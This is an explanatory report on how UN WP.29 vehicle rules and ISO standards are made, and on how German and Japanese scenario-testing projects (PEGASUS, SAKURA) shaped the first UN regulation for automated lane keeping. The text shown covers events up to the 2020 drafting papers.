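# How national industry testing projects become international AI safety rules

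## How international vehicle rules are made, and why self-driving cars needed new tests

Many of the world's car rules come from a United Nations committee in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). Governments there agree on requirements for brakes, lamps, seat belts and exhaust gases, and for about a decade they have also worked on self-driving vehicles. In June 2026 they approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Some of the test methods behind the UN's rules for self-driving vehicles started in national research projects, mainly German and Japanese ones. Some of these methods also went into voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

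The tests evaluate automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions.

Governments have a similar problem with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Since 2023, several have set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models or develop ways to test them, whatever their current official names. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a planned test of what an AI model or agent can do or how it behaves. No treaty obliges one country to accept another's evaluations. Vehicle regulators have had such a treaty since 1958, and its rules explain much of how one country's test can become an international one.

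### Who writes the text and who votes

WP.29 belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but any UN member can take part. Six specialist working parties do the technical drafting. One of them, GRVA, covers automated and connected vehicles. WP.29 created it in 2018 by converting its working party on brakes and running gear.

UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a guide for governments thinking of joining, describes how a proposal reaches a vote. A government, or a regional organisation such as the EU, submits the proposal in writing. A steering committee checks it against WP.29's mandate and recommends it for the work programme. WP.29 then assigns it to a working party, which may spend years on it before sending back a draft. If WP.29 has no serious objection, it passes the draft to the committee of the relevant treaty, where the countries that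 have joined the treaty vote on it. Most seats on the steering committee go to the chairs and vice-chairs of the various bodies. The rules also reserve seats for Japan, the United States and the EU, but for no other government.

Industry associations and other non-governmental organisations attend as advisers without a vote, but they matter a great deal to the drafting. According to UNECE, they supply technical data, sometimes pay for tests and analyses, and sometimes write proposed text when the government experts ask for it.

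Much of the detailed work happens a level further down, in informal working groups. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the committees' papers, defines these as groups of experts who can develop proposals but don't have to follow the UN's formal rules of procedure. Each group sets its own working practices. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, members of a group on side impacts with poles agreed that all papers should go to the group's secretary in advance, and that anything needing a decision should circulate two weeks before the meeting.

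Chairs and secretaries can't impose a text, but they can influence the order and timing of the work. Each working party elects its chair every year from the experts governments send. The chair of WP.29 doesn't act as a national delegate, so an alternate casts the country's vote. The chair can limit speaking time, helps decide which late papers circulate, and sits on the steering committee. UNECE staff act as the secretariat for WP.29 and its working parties. They draw up agendas, distribute documents six weeks ahead, and write the session reports. In March 2026 the chair of GRVA was a German official, and a Japanese official co-chaired the informal group on ADS.

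The ADS draft shows how the levels work together. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA asked the secretariat to submit the text to WP.29 twice, as an informal paper for the March 2026 session and as an official document for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in March the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that some provisions were still in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled wording. Governments had three months to resolve them before the vote.

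### The 1958 Agreement

Two treaties matter here, and they ask very different things of a country.

The older one, the 1958 Agreement, rests largely on *type approval*, in which a government authority certifies a vehicle type against a regulation before the manufacturer sells it. Under *mutual recognition*, countries that apply the same UN Regulation must accept one another's approvals under it. If Germany approves a car under a regulation that Japan also applies, Japanese authorities may not require further tests or documents under that regulation before the car is sold in Japan. An approval from the least demanding authority therefore counts as much as one from the strictest, so every government has a reason to care how precisely the regulation describes the test.

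Adopting a new regulation takes a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting, and at least half of all parties must be present for a quorum. All 27 EU member states have joined, and the EU's representative can cast their votes as a block, which is enough to stop any new regulation. The EU needs fewer allies to pass one when few other parties attend. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025) records that 35 of the 62 parties applying the Agreement were present at a vote in March 2026. With that turnout, a new regulation needs 28 votes. If the EU casts all 27 of its own in favor, it needs one more, and the other eight countries can stop the regulation only if they all vote no.

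The EU also fixes its position before each session. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that the Council, where the member states' governments sit, does this in a formal decision. The representatives can then accept minor changes without another decision. Anyone hoping to change the EU's position on a test method has to do it well before the vote, which in practice means in GRVA or the informal groups.

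After the vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies all the parties, and the regulation stands unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It then enters into force for every party that has neither objected nor given notice that it won't apply it. For example, regulations from the March 2026 session were due to take effect that October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments that the Secretary-General had received the draft ADS regulation on 28 July, so it was still in the waiting period for objections in early December 2026.

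A country that applies a UN regulation can keep its own law, but it must accept UN approvals as an alternative to complying with that law. It can stop applying the regulation on a year's notice. If it finds that approved cars fail the technical requirements, it reports this to the authority that issued the approval, and it may ban sales of those cars until the manufacturer fixes the fault. If the fault isn't fixed within three months, the issuing authority must normally withdraw the approval.

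Joining the treaty does not by itself commit a country to much. Cambodia joined in February 2026 and declared in its accession document that none of the regulations would bind it (United Nations, *Cambodia*, 2026).

### The 1998 Agreement

The United States relies on *self-certification* and has never based its system on type approval. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the rules, and the government checks afterwards. The 1958 Agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative, but the agreement's main benefit, the mutual acceptance of approvals, is of little use to a country that issues none. UNECE's 2019 membership lists show the United States, Canada, China and India under the second treaty but not under the 1958 Agreement.

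That second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, came out of negotiations led by Japan, the United States and the European Community. It produces *global technical regulations*, which contain requirements and test methods but leave each country to check compliance in its own way. The treaty does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals. Adopting a regulation takes consensus, so one objection from a party present and voting defeats it, while abstentions don't count. If the objecting government doesn't explain its objection in writing within 60 days, its vote counts as a yes.

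A government that votes for a regulation must put it through its normal domestic procedure and try to decide quickly whether to adopt it. It may decide against adoption, but must then notify the UN within 60 days and give its reasons. If it has not decided after a year, it must send the UN a progress report, and another for each further year without a decision. These requirements don't apply to countries that did not vote for the regulation.

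So rules are easier to adopt under the 1958 Agreement than under the 1998 Agreement, but they have heavier consequences. WP.29 can make rules on the same subject under both agreements, and failure under one doesn't prevent adoption under the other. It used both for ADS in 2026, with a UN Regulation for type-approval countries and a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main elements of the global technical regulation as a safety management system; virtual, track and road testing; a documented safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe); and monitoring after release.

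Under the 1998 Agreement, any party can also ask for one of its own regulations to be added to a "Compendium of Candidates" for global harmonisation. This takes a third of the votes, including at least one from the EU, Japan or the United States. A test from anywhere else therefore needs the support of at least one of those three to be listed.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, rather than governments as such. Germany's is DIN and Japan's is the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee, and some members are private associations. A new standard usually begins when a member sends a proposal to a technical committee, which for road vehicles is ISO/TC 22. The committee takes on the work if two-thirds of its voting members agree and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to supply experts.

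National bodies nominate those experts, often from companies, and the experts write the working draft under a convenor. The committee may then comment on the draft before all national bodies get twelve weeks to vote on it as a "Draft International Standard". It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the experts make technical changes after that, an eight-week final ballot follows. The process commonly takes about three years.

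No law obliges a company to follow the resulting standard, but a regulation can make it binding by referring to it. At the March 2026 session, the parties to the 1958 Agreement voted 35 to 0 to require the bodies that audit manufacturers' management systems to comply with ISO/IEC 17021, a standard for auditors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) lists two less prominent amendments, one to bring the UN's rules on dashboard symbols into line with the latest version of ISO 2575 and another to accept an updated ISO standard as an alternative in the rules on hydrogen vehicles.

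The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would be suitable. Under the 1998 Agreement, anyone proposing a global technical regulation must identify the known voluntary standards on the subject. A carmaker can also make a standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

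### Why the old tests ran out

Both treaties require a regulation to include a test method. For most parts of a car, this has meant a fixed manoeuvre or a laboratory procedure. In one test in UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes, a driver brakes from 100 km/h on a good dry surface, and the car must stop within 70 metres. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, gives the example of curtain airbags. Engineers measure inflation time and fill capacity across a range of temperatures and impacts, then crash some cars. Such parts are fairly simple, and a laboratory can recreate the conditions in which they work.

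The approach also relies on an unwritten assumption that a human driver will deal with everything else. An ADS takes over that job. A *scenario* is a described sequence of traffic events used to test an ADS, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The outcome of that scenario depends on both cars' speeds, the gap between them, how sharply the other car moves across and how wet the road is. Passing at one combination of values is little evidence that the ADS would pass at another, and a developer who knows the combination beforehand can tune the system to it. Every ADS has an *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. This narrows the problem, but even a domain as limited as motorways in dry weather contains far more situations than a test track can stage one by one.

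An alternative is to let the cars drive and count the crashes, but by 2015 Google's test fleet had driven too little to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths. It had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough.

They start from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose first that the automated fleet never kills anyone. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a fatality, the probability of getting through *n* miles is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with confidence *C* that the fleet is at least as safe as the benchmark, one needs

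n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95% and R at 99.9999989%, this comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need to drive for 12.5 years without a death.

Real fleets will have fatal crashes, so the more useful calculation allows for them. Suppose the automated cars really are 20% safer than people, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. How far must they go before the difference stands out from chance? Writing H for the human rate and A for the automated one, the formula is

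n = A × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − A))²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95% confidence that an apparent improvement is not luck. The 0.842 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, which is called power. The result is 11.3 billion miles, which people have since quoted as "11 billion". Over that distance, the automated cars would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with an average of about 124 for human drivers. That gap of 25 deaths is roughly the smallest that can be distinguished from chance at these levels of confidence and power. Without the power requirement, the distance drops to 5 billion miles, but the test would then have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

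The report gives the same sums for injuries and crashes, which are much more common. The years assume the same hundred cars.

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
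| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 11 billion figure depends heavily on its assumptions. For a 5% improvement instead of 20%, the requirement is 215 billion miles. A system that halved the death rate would need only about 1.1 billion by the same formula, though the approximation is rough at that point because only six deaths would be expected. The benchmark covers all American traffic, including motorcycles and lorries, and excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and so lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known exactly, which they admit is generous. The rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, and a changing benchmark requires still more miles. The formula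 also assumes that the cars' death rate stays constant, which is questionable when their makers keep changing the software.

A regulator might instead accept proof that the cars are not much worse than human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that this could take fewer miles. The mileage needed for injuries and crashes is also lower than the headline figure. A thousand cars would cover the 161 million miles in about nine months. That helps in assessing a fleet already in service, but much less when an authority has to decide before the first car is sold.

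A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car's safety before the driving starts. A researcher whose team reworked the problem makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety. The researcher argues that nobody builds such a car without extensive precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This is surely closer to how an approval authority thinks, but it doesn't solve the problem with distance testing. The researcher finds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a run of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it.

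Kalra and Paddock listed possible sources of that earlier confidence, including simulation, mathematical modelling, pilot studies and tests built on scenarios and behaviour, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even with all of them. Scenarios appealed to regulators in particular because a regulation can contain a written description of a cut-in, with numbers attached, in a way that it can't contain a billion miles of driving. To choose the scenarios and numbers, somebody first needed records of how people actually drive.

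## 2016 to 2020: German and Japanese projects turn traffic data into test scenarios

German carmakers and suppliers began to pool such records in January 2016, in a research project called PEGASUS. Its budget was 34.5 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid 16.3 million, according to *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, a summary by BASt, Germany's federal road research institute. The 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the large suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, several small simulation and measurement firms, and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work. PEGASUS was due to end in December 2018 but ran for another six months within the same budget.

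The partners mainly wanted to know how good an automated vehicle has to be and how to prove that it is that good. In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its share of the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues also list narrower questions: how well people and machines drive, how engineers can make sure that the test cases are complete, which results should come from which kind of test, and where the project's own method has gaps. Bosch worked on the gaps, so some of the most detailed criticism of PEGASUS comes from inside the project.

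To keep the problem manageable, the partners worked on one example, a "highway chauffeur" that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies. The driver may do something else but must take over when the system signals. The basic function does not cover roadworks, motorway exits or extreme weather.

Testing by distance driven was impractical even for this limited system. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Steininger 2019), a talk by a TÜV SÜD engineer, gives a German counterpart to Kalra and Paddock's calculations. German motorways had one fatal accident per 614 million kilometres, and showing with 95% confidence that a system halves that risk would take 6.14 billion kilometres of driving.

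### From traffic records to a safety argument

PEGASUS presented its alternative at a Japanese government workshop in 2018. Engineers work out requirements from laws, standards and guidelines, and from what the public is likely to accept. They also collect data from test drives, long-term observation of ordinary drivers, driving simulators, computer simulations and accident files. They convert the data to a common format, measure how critical each situation was, and match it to a type of scenario. A database stores each type with the range of values it can take. Engineers then add pass criteria to turn the scenarios into test cases.

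Every scenario type is run in simulation. Software automatically varies the values, looks for crashes, and maps the border between the combinations the system handles and those it doesn't.

Engineers run a selection of scenarios on the proving ground, including critical cases from the simulator and tests that existing regulations or consumer ratings require. In one test, a soft dummy car cut in from the right in front of the test vehicle on a three-lane track. In others, the surrounding traffic consisted of cars that drove themselves along exact paths, with a safety driver on board. The engineers then replayed the track runs in simulation to check the simulator.

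Road tests follow a plan for route, weather and time of day, but they have no direct link to the list of test cases. They are partly meant to find unexpected situations, which go back into the database.

In the final step, engineers evaluate the results, assess the remaining risk and build a safety argument. Their target came from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which said in 2017 that such systems are reasonable if they promise to do less harm on balance than human drivers. Steininger conceded that nobody can give valid statistical proof of this before a system goes on sale. Makers would have to keep monitoring and improving the system afterwards.

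### One cut-in at three levels

PEGASUS describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, a *logical scenario* gives a range of values for each parameter, and a *concrete scenario* gives one exact value for each.

A cut-in on a motorway shows the difference. The ranges below come from the latest edition (2026) of the *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework*, which the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) first published in October 2020. The last column gives one possible set of values from those ranges. "Time to collision" is the time until the two cars would touch if both kept their speed.

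| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Keeps its lane at a steady speed | 40 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 100 km/h |
| Other car | Drives in the lane to the right, signals, then moves across | 40 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 70 km/h |
| Time to collision | Short | 1 to 3 seconds, in steps of 1 | 2 seconds |
| Duration of the lane change | Quick or slow | 1 to 5 seconds, in steps of 1 | 3 seconds |
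| Other car's acceleration while changing lane | Brakes, speeds up or does neither | −9 to +9 m/s², in steps of 1 | 0 |

In the concrete version, the automated car closes in at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), so two seconds to collision means a gap of about 17 metres. A test team can set up these conditions on a track, and two laboratories can run the same test.

The logical version contains 28,500 combinations. More than half make no sense, because at steady speeds a time to collision exists only if the automated car is the faster one. The remaining 12,825 are far too many to test on a track, but a simulator can manage them. Other scenarios have more parameters. PEGASUS's own example, a traffic jam on a rainy bend, also has ranges for lane width, curve radius, air temperature and raindrop size.

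The three levels are also useful to regulators. An authority can publish the ranges but choose the exact values only on the day of the test, so developers can't tune their systems to those values.

### How recorded traffic becomes ranges and probabilities

Someone could choose round numbers for a range, as the 10 km/h steps suggest. JAMA also describes how to derive ranges from real traffic, again using a cut-in as the example.

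Fixed cameras and cars fitted with sensors first record how vehicles move. Engineers convert the positions into distances along and across the road, so that a bend doesn't look like a lane change. Software then searches for cut-ins, in which a car moves from the next lane into the lane of a car behind it. The car cutting in must be slower than the car behind and no more than 100 metres ahead of it, with no other vehicle between them. Its sideways speed must rise steadily from zero and then fall back to zero.

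For each cut-in, the software notes the speeds of both cars, the difference between them, the gap, and the highest sideways speed. The next step is to see which of these go together. In the Japanese motorway data, the speed difference and the gap were correlated, while the sideways speed had little to do with either. The engineers could therefore treat it as independent and multiply:

P(speed difference, gap, sideways speed) ≈ P(speed difference, gap) × P(sideways speed)

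Suppose one recorded cut-in in 1,000 has a certain combination of speed difference and gap, and one in 100 has a certain sideways speed. All three should then occur together in about one cut-in in 100,000, even if the cameras never recorded such a case.

Combinations whose probability is above a chosen threshold count as "reasonably foreseeable", and an automated car has to be tested against them. The threshold is a political choice, because it can't be derived from the data and JAMA says it should reflect considerations such as social acceptability.

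Testers still need to pick concrete values within the range. PEGASUS used software to search for the critical ones. The Japanese method concentrates on the border between crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid and crashes that such a driver could not, so it requires a model of that driver.

One problem with the probabilities is that ordinary traffic contains few near-crashes. *Towards the Harmonization of Safety Assessment Methods of Automated Driving*, a joint white paper by SAKURA, SIP-adus and HEADSTART (two Japanese research programmes and an EU project), acknowledges that for most scenarios the recordings contain too few critical events for statistically significant results. The Japanese researchers therefore generated artificial critical scenarios by extrapolating from the data. The estimates are weakest for the rare, violent cut-ins that matter most, because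 they depend on the shape of a fitted curve.

Speh and colleagues raise the other problem, which is that the recordings show traffic around human drivers. An automated car that strictly keeps a safe distance leaves more room in front, so other drivers will probably cut in more often. They split the probability of an accident into three factors:

P(accident) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(the critical situation ends in an accident)

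Testing a car against cut-ins gives an estimate of the last factor. The first two depend on how the car behaves in ordinary traffic, and nobody knows how many dangerous situations human drivers defuse by looking ahead. The group working on safety levels gave up on expressing the system's safety as a single figure because it could neither guarantee a complete set of scenarios nor calculate the probability of a particular concrete scenario, so it could not convert test results into accidents per kilometre.

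### SAKURA starts from the driving task

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry began funding its own project, SAKURA, in mid-2018. JAMA provided technical and strategic leadership, and the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) was among the research institutions involved. The first phase ran until March 2021 and dealt mainly with motorways.

SAKURA adapted PEGASUS's three levels and said so in the white paper. It differed in how it arrived at the functional scenarios. Its engineers didn't begin by sorting recordings. They divided driving into perceiving, deciding and operating the vehicle, and asked what could disturb each of these:

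- *Perception disturbances* stop the sensors from detecting something correctly. A lorry reflects radar so strongly, for instance, that its echo can drown out that of a motorcycle beside it.
- *Traffic disturbances* come from the layout of the road and the movements of other road users. The cut-in belongs here.
- *Vehicle-stability disturbances* affect a car that has perceived and decided correctly but can't control its own motion, because of wind, a slippery surface or an uneven load.

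The split is useful for conditions such as rain, which affects an automated car in at least two ways. Drops weaken the sensors' signals and water on the road reduces the tyres' grip, and each effect needs its own test.

The argument for this approach is that engineers can hope to list all the physical ways in which a situation on the road can disturb a sensor, a decision or a tyre, because these are limited even though the situations are endless. JAMA gives the example of vehicles hidden behind other vehicles. A lorry directly ahead can hide a car in nine positions, depending on which way the road bends. The tests need to cover only five of these, because a nearer car leaves less time to react, and a system that copes with it should also cope with one farther away.

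Traffic data are used later, to fill in the ranges and check for omissions. According to a summary by the SAKURA Project, outside contractors collected the data on motorways with instrumented cars and fixed cameras.

SAKURA also had an international purpose. Its stated aims included harmonising data collection and coordinating work on standards, and it proposed the international standard that became ISO 34502. One of the stated objectives of JAMA's guide is a common technical understanding to support international standards and regulations. PEGASUS was also intended to produce results for regulators, but its main aim was to help German companies bring their existing prototypes to market.

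### What the two projects shared and where they differed

The PEGASUS project drew on a wider mix of evidence than SAKURA, including accident files and driving simulator studies. BASt, an associated partner of PEGASUS, also tested how people take back control from an automated car in motorway traffic around Cologne and Bonn. SAKURA focused more on measuring vehicle paths and calculating probabilities from them.

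Public money covered slightly less than half of PEGASUS's budget, and industry paid the rest. In Japan, the ministry funded SAKURA, although the carmakers' association had a leading role in it. In Germany, partners such as Bosch recorded drives in their own test cars and uploaded them to a shared database run by fka, a research company in Aachen. Japan used outside contractors, which gave it a source of data that didn't depend on any one carmaker's test fleet.

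PEGASUS and SAKURA both left the hardest judgement, what counts as safe, to others. SAKURA held that the authorities should decide. PEGASUS proposed pass criteria in four stages but left how to combine them to judgement. In one of Steininger's examples, a test case passed overall after failing the first two stages.

The project teams knew each other well. PEGASUS held international days at its halfway event in Aachen in November 2017 and its final event in May 2019, and took part in symposia in Tokyo, Vienna and San Francisco. Steininger lists the Japanese economy ministry, JAMA, Toyota, Honda and Nissan among PEGASUS's contacts, along with ISO working groups and the carmakers' world association, OICA, which connected the project to the UN's work. The list also includes RAND, the institute that produced the 11-billion-mile figure.

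Smaller countries also took part in these discussions. Singapore's test centre for automated vehicles, CETRAN, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, appear among PEGASUS's contacts. The EU's HEADSTART project, which ran from 2019 to 2021, tried to combine the European methods. It added recordings from drones and roadside sensors, and a procedure that assigns each test case to simulation or the track according to what the two methods can do. By the time regulators needed a method, engineers in several countries already shared a vocabulary for describing scenarios.

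### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

A car can pass every test on a list and still crash in a situation that nobody thought to include. JAMA makes this objection to PEGASUS. If a list comes from recordings, its coverage depends on how much was recorded, and it can't guarantee anything about future traffic. Publicly available recordings also consist mostly of images and vehicle paths, which often don't show why a sensor failed.

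Speh and colleagues had reached much the same view inside PEGASUS. They describe two ways an incomplete method can mislead. The selection can leave out a test that would have exposed a fault, or the car can pass a test that was easier than the real situation, leading engineers to credit it with an ability it doesn't have. A measure of how critical a situation is can cause both errors, by missing dangerous scenes and by flagging harmless ones. It also doesn't help with situations that are easy for people and become dangerous only because of a weakness in the automated system, since these don't look critical until the system fails.

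Bosch's team suggested three ways to make gaps in the test scenarios less likely, although none of them can show that no gaps remain. Engineers can model how the elements of a traffic scene relate to each other and use the model to generate scenes that nobody has recorded. They can spend part of the testing on scenarios that the selection rejected. They also have to keep observing traffic, because it changes.

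The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) derived its list of test scenarios from the driving task and then checked it against accidents. It used data from three countries.

In Japan, JAMA checked the framework's coverage using 633,639 accident records from 2018 and 2019, keeping only the collisions between vehicles. It then substituted an automated car for either vehicle wherever that was plausible, which produced about a million accident scenes. The framework covered 99.89% of them. A similar check for cyclists found 99.85% coverage.

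These figures show, in effect, that the framework has a category for every kind of movement the accident records distinguish, but not whether the ranges within each category are wide enough. JAMA sorted the scenes by type of road, what the automated car was doing, what the other vehicle was doing and where it came from. The 1,136 scenes counted as uncovered are exactly those in which the other vehicle's behaviour falls under "other". The check would have revealed a forgotten manoeuvre, but it could not test the ranges because it put gentle and violent cut-ins in the same category.

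The American check gave a very different result. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, sorts the situations that lead to crashes into 37 categories, 16 of which occur on motorways. JAMA's framework covered six of those 16. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts accidents rather than categories, and six common categories could contain most crashes. JAMA says the other ten mainly involve illegal behaviour or events that no driver could prevent. Leaving out the unpreventable events is reasonable if the purpose is to decide which crashes should count against a system. Leaving out illegal behaviour is harder to justify, because automated cars will share the road with people who break the rules, and careful human drivers allow for many of the common violations.

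JAMA partly accepts this. It compared its framework with Germany's in-depth accident study and concluded that accidents from illegal behaviour or very uncertain causes call for both additions to the scenarios and measures outside engineering.

At the level of functional scenarios, the Japanese approach answers the objection better than a catalogue of recordings can, because someone who doubts the list can examine the reasoning behind it and look for a missing disturbance. The objection still applies at the logical level, because the ranges for traffic come from a finite set of recordings.

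### The follow-on projects

Both countries continued the work with projects aimed at these gaps. In Japan, the Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP) simulates what cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) would detect, so it can address sensor failures that records of vehicle paths can't explain. *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (Inoue, 2024) reports that on public roads, a recognition system identified 98.2% of traffic signals in normal weather and 98.4% in rain of a few millimetres an hour. In the simulator, the rate fell from 98.9% in normal weather to 86.8% in intense rain. Testers simulated intense rain because they can't produce it on demand on a public road, so the road tests didn't confirm the lower figure.

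Since fiscal year 2023 the economy ministry has commissioned DIVP, SAKURA and a third project, AD-URBAN, to work together on a two-stage test. The first stage simulates the sensors to find the limits of what the car would recognise. The second applies those limits to a traffic scenario and checks whether the car still avoids a collision. In one run, the automated car got stuck at a junction because it couldn't make out a crossing vehicle against a building and its shadow.

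PEGASUS had two successors: SET Level (2019 to 2022), which built simulation tools, and VVM (2019 to 2023), which worked on the safety argument. Mosebach (2022) explains in *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* that VVM separates the behaviour that law and society require, the behaviour that engineers specify and test under controlled conditions, and the car's real behaviour in uncontrolled traffic. A developer has to give evidence for each and keep the three consistent. The claim that the scenarios are complete then becomes one part of a larger argument. It needs its own support, and later experience on the road can overturn it.

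In June 2022, people from VVM, SET Level, DIVP, JAMA and JARI met for a workshop on tools, models and data. That October, Mosebach's list of open questions still included how different countries could handle their laws and criteria for acceptable risk in a harmonised way.

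## 2019 to 2021: Japanese and German methods enter the first UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in Geneva on 24 June 2020, was the first UN regulation for a car that drives itself. It covered automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake within one lane. The regulation allowed them only in passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions. In practice, that meant motorway traffic jams. The driver could do something else but had to stay ready to take over. If the driver ignored a takeover request for ten seconds or more, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

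The drafters had to decide which crashes an automated car must be able to avoid, a question PEGASUS and SAKURA had left to the authorities. The regulation uses both a simulated human driver built on Japanese research and a one-line formula that Germany defended to decide this.

### The 2019 safety principle

Both answers go back to a sentence in a framework document on automated vehicles that WP.29 issued in 2019. As the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association quotes it, such vehicles must not cause accidents with injuries or deaths "that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". JAMA treats the two conditions as independent of each other, which gives four kinds of event:

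| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonably foreseeable** | The car must avoid the accident. If it doesn't, it isn't safe enough. | The car can only reduce the harm. |
| **Not foreseeable** | Makers collect such cases and use them to improve the system. | Society deals with the consequences, for example through insurance. |

JAMA's safety tests cover only events that are both foreseeable and preventable, and JAMA leaves the rest to best efforts. This reading fits the Japanese method, which uses SAKURA's traffic probabilities to judge whether an event is foreseeable and a model driver to judge whether it is preventable.

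JAMA excludes what it calls "pre-critical" situations, such as following a vehicle whose load looks likely to fall off. It argues that makers compete on how well their cars anticipate trouble, and that nobody can write a uniform scenario for a danger that may never materialise. That is a fair point about writing tests, but a careful human driver drops back from a badly loaded lorry. If a car doesn't, the resulting crash was surely both foreseeable and preventable in the ordinary sense of the words. JAMA's tests begin when the danger is already present, so they don't measure how well a car avoids getting into it.

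The principle also sets no standard for who must be able to prevent the accident. A racing driver could avoid more crashes than a tired commuter, and a computer with good radar might avoid more than either. Authorities could not fail a car under the principle until someone chose a standard.

### Japan co-chairs one group and Germany is secretary of another

A Japanese expert already co-chaired the group that would work on this, a GRVA task force on testing automated vehicles. After meeting in Japan and China, the task force proposed a broader role for itself under a new name, Validation Method for Automated Driving (VMAD). According to the session report kept with GRVA's *Proposal for Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedures*, other members wanted more precise objectives and a clearer timetable, and GRVA did not adopt the proposal.

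At its next session, GRVA drafted new terms of reference for VMAD and for companion groups on functional requirements and on data recorders. GRVA's chair reported this to WP.29 in June 2019. Industry was by then nervous about the schedule, and at the same meeting the carmakers' world association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA presented a paper titled *How to secure delivery of ALKS new UN Regulation?* (2019).

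An older informal group on "automatically commanded steering functions" was responsible for the text of the ALKS regulation, and Germany provided the group's secretary. According to the session report that accompanies OICA's *ALKS* (2020), a set of proposed amendments, the German expert presented the draft to GRVA in February 2020 with some sections still empty, as placeholders for VMAD and the group on data recorders.

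A German official presented the main text, while a Japanese official co-chaired the group that was to fill one of its gaps. The final regulation is divided the same way, with the formula in the main text and the simulated driver in an appendix. The officials' roles probably helped decide where each proposal ended up, but they can't fully explain it, since every participating government could object to either proposal.

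### The papers of January to March 2020

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists 118 papers on the regulation for 2020 alone. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* counts 34 papers for a single session of the steering group in January.

Japan had moved early. The catalogue date on Japan's *Proposal for ALKS traffic disturbance scenario* (2021) must be wrong, because the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had already responded to Japan's proposal in its *Comments on proposal for traffic disturbance test scenarios for ALKS* (2019), which bears the date 19 December 2019. The main papers that followed were these:

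| Date in 2020 | From | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | European Commission | Draft annex on auditing the manufacturer |
| 14 and 15 January | France and Germany | Technical requirements and a matrix of tests, for VMAD |
| 20 January | France and Germany | Technical requirements and test protocols, for the steering group |
| 21 January | CLEPA and OICA | Feedback on proposed deceleration thresholds |
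| 23 January | Japan | Performance thresholds for cut-in tests |
| 6 February | VMAD | Draft appendix on critical traffic scenarios |
| 10 February | Germany | Reasons for the cut-in requirement |
| 10 February | China | Comments on the test specifications |
| 12 February | OICA | Criteria for avoiding a collision in a cut-in |
| 14 February | VMAD subgroup | Why the critical scenarios are necessary |

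The work was roughly divided, with the Commission drafting the audit, France and Germany writing the physical tests, and Japan supplying the critical scenarios. France and Germany took their test proposals to both groups within a week, a sensible step while it was unclear which group would handle the subject.

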